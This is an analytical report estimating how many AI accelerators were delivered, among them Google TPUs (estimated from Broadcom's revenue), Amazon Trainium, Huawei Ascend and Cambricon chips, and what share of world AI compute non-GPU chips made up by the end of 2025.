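Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin on these chips at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. Broadcom has never disclosed the figure, but it said in 2025 that its margin on XPUs was lower than its company-wide margin, which was in the mid to high 70s. UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 an analyst suggested 45–50%, but Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly rejected that, saying AI margins would be fairly consistent with those on the company's other chips.

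The table shows Epoch AI's costs and prices, along with what a billion dollars buys at the median price.

| TPU | Production cost | Price range | Median price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | 294,000 | 41,000 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
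| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

One semiconductor research firm's price estimates for the v5e, v5p and v6e are close to these medians. Estimates for the v7 vary more. The same firm estimated its price at $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

The last two columns show that the compute estimate depends on which generation Google was buying. The same spending buys a third fewer chips but three times the compute if it goes to v6e instead of v5e. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its production timeline and margin range, mainly so that new generations replaced old ones sooner. The revision raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36%, but its estimates of chip numbers and cost by only 5% and 3%.

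A shift between v6e and v7 has the opposite effect, changing the number of chips much more than the total compute. Epoch AI's quarterly table includes far more v6e chips than the rough split used in the earlier comparison with Nvidia. For the same financial year, the table gives about 2.8 million chips instead of 2.3 million, but almost the same compute (2.4 million H100e instead of 2.3 million).

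Google does not disclose when it switches production from one TPU generation to the next, so Epoch AI relies on launch dates, press reports and conversations with experts. It believes that Google switches quickly, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Google makes two lines of TPUs in parallel, one aimed at inference, such as v5e and v6e, and one of larger training chips, such as v5p and v7. Estimates for a generation's first quarters are especially uncertain. For July to September 2025, the 90% interval was 563,000–921,000 chips for the v6e, which was in full production, and 24,000–78,000 for the v7, which had just entered production.

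### Broadcom's third quarter of 2026

Broadcom's AI revenue has grown quickly since then. Constellation Research's *Broadcom AI revenue surges in fiscal first quarter* (2026) reports $8.4 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Second-quarter AI revenue was about $10.8 billion. Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026) reports $16.7 billion for the third quarter, which ended on 2 August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

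Tan said on the earnings call that XPUs made up 73% of third-quarter AI revenue, or $12.2 billion, according to the transcript in Statement Dog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The XPU share varies by quarter. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by XPU Momentum* describes networking as a growing part of AI revenue in the first quarter, with a further increase expected in the second. An analyst who kept using 65% for XPUs would have estimated 11% fewer TPUs for the third quarter.

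Broadcom does not say how much of the $12.2 billion came from TPUs. It delivered Ironwoods (v7) in high volume to both Google and the AI developer Anthropic, and began production shipments of the TPU 8i to Google. It also shipped Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. The bank HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026, so 80% is a fair starting point for TPUs. If they were nearly all v7s at $12,000 each:

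$16.7 billion × 0.73 × 0.80 ÷ $12,000 ≈ 813,000 TPUs

At 2.33 H100e each, they add up to 1.9 million H100e. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, estimates roughly 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e. It also finds that the number of chips grew by about 65% from the previous quarter while compute doubled, because of a shift to more powerful chips. The previous quarter would then have had about 485,000 chips averaging 2.1 H100e, which would fit a mix of v7s and some leftover v6es. The new average of 2.5 is slightly more than a v7 provides, which would fit if the shipments included a few 8i chips.

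Other combinations of inputs give the same answer, so the match does not confirm the ones used here. Broadcom's margin is one of those inputs. Its chip division spent 6% of revenue on operating expenses and had an operating margin of 61%, so its gross margin must have been about 67%. (The transcript has 76%, apparently with the digits swapped.) If the gross margin was 68% on its ordinary chips and 75–80% on its AI networking chips, it was about 62–64% on XPUs. At 63%, a v7 that costs $5,050 to make would sell for $13,650. With that price and a TPU share of 90%, the count is 804,000.

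In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their starting values. The range for the TPU part is a judgement that allows for HSBC's forecast being somewhat too high or much too low.

| Input | Range | TPUs in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| XPU part of AI revenue | 72.5–73.5% | 0.81–0.82 million |
| TPU part of XPU revenue | 70–95% | 0.71–0.97 million |
| Production cost of a v7 | $4,600–5,500 | 0.89–0.74 million |
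| Broadcom's margin | 50–65% | 0.97–0.68 million |
| Price (cost and margin together) | $9,800–14,700 | 1.00–0.66 million |

The price per chip affects the estimate most, and most of the uncertainty about the price comes from the margin. The share of XPU revenue that comes from TPUs matters almost as much, and it will probably matter more than the margin as Broadcom's other customers grow.

The estimate ranges from 0.58 million chips, in the worst case for both price and TPU part, to 1.18 million in the best case for both. Treating the two input ranges as independent 90% intervals, as a simulation would, narrows this to about 0.64–1.07 million.

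Estimating compute is harder still, because an 8i could count as either 2.6 or 5.1 H100e. If a tenth of the chips are 8i, 800,000 TPUs equal 1.9 or 2.1 million H100e, a difference small enough to ignore. If half are 8i, the total is 2.0 or 3.0 million. Broadcom planned to increase 8i shipments sharply in its fourth quarter, so the choice between the two values will soon matter more than the margin does.

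### Where the method is under strain

The revenue method worked well for TPUs when one supplier sold bare chips to one dominant buyer, but several parts of that arrangement are now changing.

The most obvious gap in estimates based on Broadcom's revenue is the TPU 8t, because MediaTek supplies it and Google's payments for it do not pass through Broadcom. On the September call, Tan said Broadcom was already shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier, so the omission was probably small through mid-2026. But every 100,000 8t chips will add about 320,000 H100e to Google's capacity without adding to Broadcom's revenue. You's estimate explicitly covers Broadcom's TPU shipments, and later figures of this kind will not cover all TPUs. MediaTek's accounts may eventually fill the gap, though using them would require separate guesses about its revenue split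 and margin.

Broadcom's rack sales to Anthropic could make revenue-based TPU estimates too high. Broadcom said in 2025 that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks containing its XPUs, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Tan later named Anthropic as the buyer and Google's TPUs as the chips. A rack also contains boards, cables, cooling and power equipment, so if Broadcom records the whole rack as XPU revenue, dividing that revenue by a chip price overestimates the number of TPUs. Suppose that $3 billion of a quarter's revenue came from racks sold at $24,000 per TPU. Dividing by a chip price of $12,000 would give 250,000 TPUs, twice the real number of 125,000.

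A complete installation costs much more still. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a first $35 billion financing round, arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for one gigawatt of Anthropic's computing. A gigawatt would power 500,000 to a million Ironwoods, depending on how much each one draws and whether the gigawatt includes cooling. That works out at $35,000–70,000 per chip, so the money presumably pays for a great deal besides TPUs.

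Broadcom's direct sales of TPUs to Anthropic also make growth in Google's capital spending a weaker check on how many TPUs Broadcom sells, because that spending doesn't include the chips Anthropic buys. An estimate of "Google's share" of Broadcom's revenue may or may not include those chips.

Subtracting the other XPU customers is also getting harder, because Broadcom now has six. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, OpenAI has a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its own chips in 2027, and Meta expects to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA by the end of 2028. Broadcom thinks OpenAI could be its second-largest XPU customer in 2028, behind Anthropic and ahead of Google. An error in the estimate for OpenAI would then carry over directly into the TPU count.

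According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it also plans to buy Google's TPUs. If it does, a payment from OpenAI to Broadcom might not be for an OpenAI chip.

Broadcom has started to state its customers' plans in gigawatts. It expects Anthropic to add 5 gigawatts of 8i chips in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. Once the power draw of an 8i is known, analysts can convert those plans into chip counts without estimating a price, though the planned chips may not all be delivered.

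The chip estimate also depends on memory prices. Epoch AI estimates that HBM costs $10–20 per gigabyte. At $15, the 192 GB in a v7 cost about $2,900, more than half the chip's production cost. If memory became 50% more expensive, the v7 would cost Broadcom about $1,400 more to make. The price Google pays would rise to about $13,400 if Broadcom passed on only the extra cost, or to $15,600 if it kept a 60% margin on that cost. At $15,600 per chip, the same revenue would correspond to 23% fewer chips than at $12,000.

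The first case is probably closer to the truth. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's finance chief, said that XPUs' growing memory content was lowering the company's gross margin, which is what would happen if Broadcom earned a lower margin on memory than on its own designs. The 8i has 288 GB, 50% more than the v7, so price estimates based on a fixed margin will become less reliable as the 8i's share of shipments grows.

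### Checks against supply and other counts

A second Epoch AI model estimates the supply of three chip inputs that only a few companies provide: advanced logic wafers, memory, and CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins logic and memory. It then compares this supply with what the estimated chip sales would have required. The comparison could show that the sales estimates are impossibly high, but it can't confirm them, because the demand side is calculated from those same estimates.

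A count based on components includes chips weeks earlier than a count based on revenue. TSMC finishes a chip's logic wafer about ten weeks before delivery, and the chip uses packaging capacity and memory about eight weeks before delivery. Unlike a revenue-based count, a component-based count also includes unsold inventory, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s, mostly intended for China, that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025.

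For 2025, the memory check is too loose to be a strong test of the TPU estimate. The TPUs in Epoch AI's quarterly table needed about 110 million gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory would cost $1.7 billion, or 5% of a world market of about $35 billion. Epoch AI could have missed half of all TPUs without the error being detectable from the size of the memory market.

By mid-2026 the check had become more useful. Memory for 800,000 TPU v7 (Ironwood) chips would cost about $2.3 billion, a fifth of the HBM market in the last quarter of 2025. The chips would also need about a fifth of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. Industry reports put that capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect 90,000–110,000 a year later, which implies about 240,000 wafers in the three months when these TPUs were packaged. If 15–20 of the chips fit on a wafer, they needed 40,000–53,000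 wafers.

The supply of logic wafers limits the estimate less. Each Ironwood has two main pieces of silicon, so 800,000 chips need 1.6 million. If each wafer yields 40 working pieces, an illustrative figure, that takes 40,000 wafers. The world supply of wafers in the same 3-nanometre class was about 445,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI derives that supply from TSMC's revenue and an assumed wafer price, and its figures for TSMC's own output are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis' estimates. All three checks are consistent with the estimate of 800,000 TPUs, but they would also be consistent with a million.

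Revenue-based estimates can also be compared with analysts' unit counts, though these disagree with each other. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, reports that production forecasts for 2026 had risen from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million. Duprey (2026), in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*, cites a newer forecast, and the tripling in the headline implies a starting point of about 2.9 million.

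Broadcom's revenue supports the lower figure. Broadcom expects $58 billion of AI revenue for the 2026 financial year, including $21.7 billion in the fourth quarter. If 70% of the $58 billion comes from XPUs, 80% of XPU revenue comes from TPUs, and the average TPU price is $12,000, Broadcom would deliver 2.7 million TPUs. To reach 4 million with the same revenue, the average price would have to be about $8,000. The research firm estimates that price for the v7, so the higher forecasts may simply assume cheaper chips.

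They may also be counting different things. Some could include TPUs from MediaTek, and others may count chips when they enter packaging, eight weeks before delivery. With shipments growing by 30–65% a quarter, that timing difference alone would make the count for a given period roughly 20–35% higher than a count of deliveries.

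## Estimating chip numbers from company statements, sites and analysts: Trainium, Ascend and others

Researchers can estimate TPU numbers from the revenue in Broadcom's accounts, but no company's accounts allow this for Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. Amazon does much of Trainium's design work itself and divides the rest among suppliers, and Huawei does not report its Ascend revenue. Estimates therefore rely on company statements, satellite images of data centres and analysts who follow the factories. Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium estimates than in any of its others.

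Epoch AI has already made one large correction to its Trainium2 estimate. In early January 2026, it put the total at about 2.5 million chips. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million, and on 23 March Epoch AI cut its estimate to that figure.

### Counting Trainium2s from their data centres

Most Trainium2s are probably in Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. The two large sites are in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Dividing the number of chips at these two sites by the sites' share of all Trainium2s gives the total.

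Satellite images show which buildings are finished and how much cooling equipment stands beside them, so analysts can estimate roughly how much power a site can use. Dividing that power by the amount needed per chip gives an estimate of the number of chips. Suppose a Trainium2 draws 500 watts, a plausible figure that Amazon has not confirmed. With cooling and other overheads, the site needs about a kilowatt per chip, so 300 megawatts would supply about 300,000 chips. Images can't show which chips are inside, though. Amazon has confirmed that New Carlisle uses Trainium2, but Madison only probably does.

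Epoch AI combined satellite evidence with Amazon's statements to estimate that New Carlisle had 714,000 chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 500,000 to 1 million. It based these figures on Amazon's report of nearly 500,000 chips in October and its plan to reach a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI had no such statement for its estimate of 320,000 chips at Madison. It says its site estimates have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the correct value, or a factor of about 1.7 for a 90% interval.

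Two more inputs turn the site counts into a total:

total Trainium2s = (New Carlisle + Madison) ÷ (a × b)

Here a is the two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and b is Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before the two sites opened, was about 15% of its year-end level, which limits a to about 85%. Epoch AI describes its range for b as a rough guess, but SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of the chips than Amazon did for its own services.

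| Input | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Madison | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| a: sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | 78% | 70–85% |
| b: Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | 75% | 60–90% |
| Total Trainium2s | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

The central values for a and b are the midpoints of their ranges. They imply that Anthropic had 1.33 million Trainium2s and that there were about 1.8 million in total, close to the 1.9 million from Epoch AI's simulation. The January estimate of 2.5 million was based on the same kind of evidence, which shows how much the result depends on judgement.

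### What the disclosure tests

Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips is near the bottom of the model's interval. If the two sites held 1.03 million chips, they had 74% of all Trainium2s, but the midpoints of a and b imply 58%. Either both shares are near the top of their ranges, for example 85% and 87%, or the site counts were too high.

Later statements point towards the site counts. On 20 April 2026, Anthropic said it was using "over one million" Trainium2 chips. If that means about 1.05 million, Anthropic had 75% of Amazon's 1.4 million, which is the midpoint for b. At the midpoint for a, the two sites would then hold about 810,000. In February, Amazon still described Project Rainier, a name it often uses for New Carlisle alone, as having "500,000+" chips. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 for Madison to 500,000 gives 820,000, close to the 810,000 calculated from Anthropic's statement.

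Epoch AI's figures for mid-2025 have a similar problem. Epoch AI estimated that the two sites had about 750,000 chips by then, but in its revised timeline Amazon had received only 750,000 Trainium2s in total. That would leave none for Anthropic's older capacity or for Amazon's own services.

The simplest explanation is that the guesses about Anthropic's share were good and the estimate for New Carlisle was too high. The evidence is not conclusive, because "over one million" could mean 1.2 million, and Amazon may have reused an old figure for Rainier.

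Analysts' production estimates would have been more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Together, these figures imply a total of 1.4 million over the two years. The match is partly luck, since the first figure was a forecast and production runs ahead of deliveries.

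### What "landed" means

Amazon (2026) wrote in its results of 5 February that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Jassy said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, so 1.4 million is a minimum, though probably close to the actual number.

"Landed" could mean delivered or running. Amazon also did not say whether the number was for 31 December or the day of the announcement. Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its estimate of deliveries through 2025 and suggested an error of around 10% either way.

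The error could be slightly larger on the high side. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2s in the second half of 2025, or about 108,000 a month. If 1.4 million had been delivered by 5 February, about 1.3 million had been delivered by the end of December. If 1.4 million were running on 5 February and chips take three months to install, the end-of-December figure was about 1.6 million. "Fully subscribed" fits running chips better, since customers can't use chips that haven't been installed. But Amazon later used "landed" for all the AI chips it had added over twelve months, which suggests deliveries.

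The number of older chips is also uncertain. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, which implies about a million older models. SemiAnalysis' production figures suggest only about 200,000. Each older chip has around 30% of a Trainium2's computing capacity, so even a million would provide less than a fifth of the total compute from Amazon's own chips.

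### Trainium in 2026

Amazon has not given another count for Trainium alone. In its April results, Amazon (2026) reported landing more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium, which means at least 1.05 million Trainiums. In Epoch AI's timeline, about 0.9 million arrived between April and December 2025, so another 150,000 or so in early 2026 would be enough to reach that minimum. That is less than half the rate of late 2025, so the true number was probably higher.

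Trainium's share of the added compute was much smaller than its share of the chip count. If 1.1 million of the chips were Trainium2s and a million were Nvidia GPUs as powerful as those in a GB200, Trainium supplied about 22% of the new H100-equivalents. If some of the chips were Trainium3s or older Nvidia GPUs instead, Trainium's share of the compute would be higher.

Epoch AI's model does not include Trainium3. Amazon made the chip generally available in December 2025, and Morgan Stanley had expected TSMC to produce about 180,000 that year, equal to about 230,000 H100e. But few can have reached data centres by the end of the year. Jassy said in remarks published in spring 2026 that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026" and was nearly fully subscribed (Amazon, 2026). Leaving it out therefore has little effect on the totals for 2025, but would seriously distort those for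 2026.

The best clue to more recent volumes comes from the October earnings call. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million in the twelve months to April, or one every 15 seconds. The compute added has probably grown faster, because Trainium3 and Nvidia's newer GPUs are more powerful than the chips they replace.

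Jassy's figure includes Nvidia GPUs, and AWS plans to add 2 million of them over two years, or about a million a year. Subtracting them leaves about 1.25 million Trainiums a year. These would equal 0.8 million H100e if all were Trainium2s and 1.6 million if all were Trainium3s, compared with about 0.7 million in 2025. The real number is probably in the upper half of that range, since Trainium3 is the newer product and Trainium2 had largely sold out by April. The calculation assumes that AWS is already installing Nvidia GPUs at the planned rate and counts each package as one chip.

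Power figures are hard to convert into chip numbers because it can be unclear what they cover. Anthropic expects "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026. At a kilowatt per chip, a million Trainium2s already need a gigawatt, so if the figure covers everything Anthropic uses, it leaves almost no room for growth. More likely, it covers only new capacity or only the power used by the chips themselves. Depending on the reading, the gigawatt could mean almost no new chips or up to a million.

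Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts of current and future chips, and OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium starting in 2027. These contracts are for later years, so a count of existing chips should exclude them.

### What a revenue run rate can and cannot show

Amazon regularly reports the revenue run rate of its chip business, which is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a year. It was over $10 billion in February 2026 and over $20 billion in April. In July, Amazon (2026) put it at over $25 billion but did not give the number of chips.

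Part of the apparent jump in Amazon's figure between February and April came from a wider definition and from rounding, so chip numbers did not double. The February figure covered Trainium and the Graviton processor, while the April one also included Nitro, a family of chips that handle networking and security in AWS servers. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said the business had grown nearly 40% in the quarter, which puts the comparable earlier figure at about $14 billion.

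For chips that Amazon rents out, the link between revenue and units is:

chips in use = rental revenue ÷ (price per hour × hours rented per year)

Amazon does not disclose Trainium's share of the $25 billion in revenue or the average price after discounts, so a chip count based on revenue has to assume both. A chip rented all year at $1 an hour brings in $8,760. At that price, half of the revenue would correspond to 1.4 million chips. With 30% of the revenue and $1.50 an hour, the estimate is 0.6 million chips. With 70% and $0.50, it is 4 million. This sevenfold range is too wide to correct a count that is uncertain by only 10–15%.

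It is also unclear how Amazon assigns revenue to its chips. Bedrock, its service for running AI models, runs mostly on Trainium, but customers pay for a model's output, so Amazon has to decide how much of that payment to count as chip revenue.

Jassy's estimate that the business would make $50 billion a year by selling its chips covers chips produced in 2026, so it is closer to a measure of deliveries than rental revenue is, which depends on all the chips in use. It still can't give a chip count without Trainium's share of the total and the price per chip. If Trainium made up $30 billion, that would be 3 million chips at $10,000 each or 1.5 million at $20,000.

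Customers' spending commitments are an even less direct measure of chip numbers, because customers will pay the money over several years, in part for chips that TSMC has not made yet. In April, Jassy reported over $225 billion in commitments for Trainium. In October, Amazon said commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than twentyfold from a year earlier, according to 财联社.

Amazon's capital spending doesn't help much in estimating its chip numbers either. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so a million of them cost about $4 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and an error of a million chips would change that total by less than 2%.

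The run rate is useful for tracking growth as long as Amazon keeps the definition the same. It rose by roughly 25% between the April and July reports, though Trainium alone may have grown faster or slower. AWS earns nothing from new chips until it has installed them and a customer is paying, so revenue lags deliveries.

### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

For Ascend, Epoch AI mainly compares estimates made by others. The figures for 2025 come from SemiAnalysis, the broker Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department, and range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. They cover two models, the 910B and the more powerful 910C.

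| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 570,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | at least 240,000 |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 65,000–160,000 |

All the H100e figures except Epoch AI's use ratings of 0.32 for the 910B and 0.8 for the 910C. The Commerce Department did not split its total between the two chips, so the low end of its range assumes only 910Bs and the high end only 910Cs.

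The estimates may differ partly because they count different chips. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei got logic silicon from TSMC and imported its high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. In that case, 200,000 and 800,000 could both be roughly right, but only the larger number would be relevant to how much compute China has.

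SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree more about how much working silicon Huawei could get than their chip totals suggest. Those totals differ by only 15%, but a 910C contains two pieces of silicon, each similar to the one in a 910B. Bernstein's estimate therefore requires about 1.05 million pieces and SemiAnalysis' about 1.46 million, which is 39% more.

Epoch AI chose SemiAnalysis's estimate because it was far more detailed and the others were known only from press reports. That choice is sensible, but Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000–620,000 H100e excludes Bernstein's figure. The interval mostly reflects uncertainty about the chips' specifications and small errors in the counts. It should extend lower to allow for the chance that SemiAnalysis is wrong.

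Analysts agreed more closely about 2024. Most put the 910B at 400,000–450,000 units, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also counted about 50,000 early 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 180,000 H100e.

For 2026 there are plans but no reported deliveries. Bloomberg reported that Huawei intended to double its 910C output from about 300,000 to about 600,000. By SemiAnalysis' count, Huawei had already made more than that in 2025. The planned increase is hard to use in an estimate because its starting point is disputed.

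### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon is a much smaller supplier, but its chip numbers are better documented because it is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, including both the Siyuan 590, its data centre accelerator, and small "edge" chips for cameras and other devices.

Epoch AI separates the two by revenue:

1. Cambricon's growth rates imply that it sold 38,943 chips and produced 25,042 in 2024. Epoch AI treats all of the production as Siyuan 590s, in line with outside estimates of 25,000–26,000, and the remaining 13,901 sales as edge chips.
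2. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan (some $65) each.
3. Edge revenue was 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
4. Subtracting them from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The first step is shaky because it subtracts production from sales and assumes that Cambricon produced no edge chips that year. But the result for 2025 hardly depends on this step. The count would be 7% higher with no edge chips and 6% lower with as many as in 2024.

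Other evidence is consistent with this estimate. Cambricon's data centre revenue implies an average price of about 58,800 yuan, just under the reported market price of 60,000–80,000 yuan. Its largest customer, probably ByteDance, accounted for 79% of revenue in 2024, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 (80%) of that year's 25,000 Siyuan 590s.

At 0.26 H100e each, Cambricon's 2025 sales equal about 29,000 H100e, a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure for Ascend. Uncertainty about the chip's performance is now a bigger problem than uncertainty about the number sold. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026, but at most 300,000 of them would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. The full target would therefore overstate the number of data centre accelerators, even if Cambricon meets it.

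### The fleets that nobody counts

Epoch AI leaves out several families of accelerators and believes that together they make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It calls its research on most of them limited and shallow. It reasons in part that a company as big in AI chips as AMD would be hard to miss.

A rough test is to add up generous estimates for each untracked chip family and see whether they come near 10% of total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the tracked chips amount to about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the untracked ones would need about 2.2 million H100e to reach that share.

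| Chips not counted | Evidence | Generous allowance (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's MTIA | "Hundreds of thousands", mostly older and weak | 180,000 |
| Microsoft's Maia | No published count | 100,000 |
| Intel's Gaudi | Goal of 200,000–250,000 for 2025 | 290,000 |
| Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova | Groq expected $500 million of revenue in 2025 | 340,000 |
| Chips by Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese firms | Not in Epoch AI's overview | 130,000 |
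| OpenAI's own chip | First shipments in 2026 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,040,000 |

The MTIA allowance assumes 900,000 chips, each equivalent to a fifth of an H100. The Gaudi allowance assumes that Intel fully met its 2025 goal, with each chip equivalent to about one H100, and sold another 40,000 chips in 2024. Intel almost certainly did worse, since it missed its $500 million target for 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in 2025.

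Each of the three startups is assigned $500 million of sales, converted to compute at the low price per H100e that Google pays for its v6e. Their customers surely paid more per H100e, and so got less compute than this estimate gives. The figures for Maia and the Chinese chips are little more than guesses. The Chinese figure assumes half a million chips as powerful as the Siyuan 590.

The uncounted chips total about 5% of world compute, so Epoch AI's claim appears to hold for the end of 2025. Doubling every allowance would raise their share only to about 9%. Because nearly all of these chips are non-GPU accelerators, omitting them understates the non-GPU share. If that share were 25% among the tracked chips, adding a million H100e of non-GPU chips would raise it to 29%.

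Epoch AI also bases the claim on component supply, but this evidence is weaker. It estimates that about $31.6 billion of high-bandwidth memory was available for 2025's chips. At $15 per gigabyte, that is 2.1 billion gigabytes, while the Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips delivered that year needed roughly 1.1 billion. Unsold stock and a wrong memory price could explain much of the gap, but so could a large number of uncounted chips. This comparison also can't detect Groq's or Cerebras's existing chips, because they don't use high-bandwidth memory.

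The 10% limit will be harder to defend for chips delivered in 2026. A hundred thousand MTIA 400s would add 300,000 H100e, more than the allowance for all of Meta's earlier MTIAs. The same number of Maia 200s would add 250,000. If chips other than TPUs, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, made up a fifth of Broadcom's XPU revenue in its third quarter, they brought in about $2.4 billion. At the price Google pays for Ironwood, that would buy about 470,000 H100e, almost half of the allowance for all uncounted chips through 2025.

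## The non-GPU share of the world's AI compute

Non-GPU accelerators made up about 28% of the AI compute delivered worldwide by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of roughly 24–31%. Epoch AI doesn't publish this share, which, like the others below, is calculated from its estimates for each chip family.

### The stock at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly table stops around 1 November 2025 for Nvidia's GPUs and for TPUs. By then Nvidia had delivered 11.4 million H100e since the start of 2022, and Google had received TPUs totalling 3.1 million H100e. Extending October's daily rates to the end of December gives about 13.2 million for Nvidia and 3.7 million for Google. Nvidia's sales were still growing, so 13.3 million is a slightly better guess for its total.

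| Chips delivered by the end of 2025 | Million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 13.3 | 12–15 |
| AMD GPUs | 1.2 | 0.9–1.6 |
| Google TPUs | 3.7 | 3.1–4.5 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Total | 20.0 | – |

The total is consistent with the "roughly 20 million" in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The TPU interval is based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which describes TPU capacity as "almost 4 million". The other intervals are based on judgement. The Nvidia interval allows for the gap between Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's own chip counts, and the Ascend interval is wide enough to include the broker Bernstein's lower estimate.

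| Share of the 20 million | Calculation | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler custom | (3.7 + 1.1) ÷ 20.0 | 24% | 21–27% |
| Non-GPU | (3.7 + 1.1 + 0.7) ÷ 20.0 | 28% | 24–31% |
| Non-Nvidia | (3.7 + 1.1 + 0.7 + 1.2) ÷ 20.0 | 34% | 30–37% |

These intervals treat the errors for different designers as independent. That is probably fair for most designers, since Epoch AI estimates each one's fleet from different evidence.

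The estimated non-GPU share is sensitive to Epoch AI's revisions. Without the January 2026 revision to the TPU model, it would be 24%. The March 2026 cut to the Trainium2 count lowered it from 30% to 28%.

Some other corrections would change the share by a few points. Using Nvidia's own chip counts would add about 0.9 million H100e of GPUs and lower the share to 26%. Counting chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta's MTIA and Intel's Gaudi, would raise it to 29% with half of the generous one-million allowance for them, or to 31% with all of it.

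The choice of number format affects the share about as much. Google's v6e alone accounted for 2.1 million H100e by the start of November 2025, based on its INT8 rate. Using its FP8 rate instead would halve that figure and lower the non-GPU share to between 23% and 24%.

Not all delivered chips were running at the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation, of which 27% was non-GPU. If it takes two quarters, the figures are about 12 million and 26%. These shares are slightly lower than the non-GPU share of deliveries because non-GPU chips made up more of the recent deliveries than of the older ones.

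### How the share grew

| Year | Deliveries (million H100e) | TPU share of TPU and Nvidia deliveries | Non-GPU share of deliveries | Non-GPU share of year-end stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 18% | 25% | 22% |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 24% | 30% | 28% |

The jump from 15% to 25% in 2024 is partly an artefact of missing data. Epoch AI has no data on Amazon, Huawei or AMD before 2024, or on TPUs before late 2022, so the 2023 row leaves out Google's older TPUs and all of Amazon's early chips. The comparison between TPUs and Nvidia isn't affected by the missing 2023 data on other designers, and it shows a steadier rise.

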